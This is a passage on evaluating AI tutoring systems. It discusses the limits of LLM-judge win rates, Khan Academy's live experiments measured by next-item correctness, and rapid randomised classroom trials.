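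The judge should only remove tutors with obvious faults, such as false statements, frequent answer leakage or replies that ignore the student's mistake. Using it to pick the three tutors with the highest win rates would be unwise, because experts' preferences in StudentBench did not correspond to detectable differences in learning. Including one of the rejected tutors in the trial would also help, because if its students learned as much as the other tutors' students, the developer would know that the judge had been screening for the wrong faults.

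Khan Academy already works in roughly this way. Udeshi and colleagues use automatic checks and read some conversations to make sure a change is safe to show students, then test it in a live experiment. They used to rely on the automatic checks to find improvements, but tutors soon scored above 80%, which left too little room to measure further gains. The checks also use saved conversations, so they miss how real students change their behaviour. When the tutor stopped giving away answers, students found new ways to get them, and some of the improvement disappeared. In five months, the team ran more than 40 live experiments, and next-item correctness rose by 10% in total.

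Next-item correctness is a much closer measure of learning than a verdict on a single response, though it doesn't show what students remember a month later. For programming courses, *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) similarly scores a tutor's feedback by whether students used it, and used it correctly, in their next version of the program.

Developers without millions of users can also run short trials. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes rapid randomised trials, led by practitioners in schools, that compared an AI science tutor called Medly with students' usual revision. A developer could use a judge to choose which versions of a tutor to trial, then compare the judge's win rates with the students' results. Finding out how well win rates predict learning would take many such comparisons, because with 12 tutors even a correlation of 0.5 between win rate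 and learning gain would not be statistically significant.
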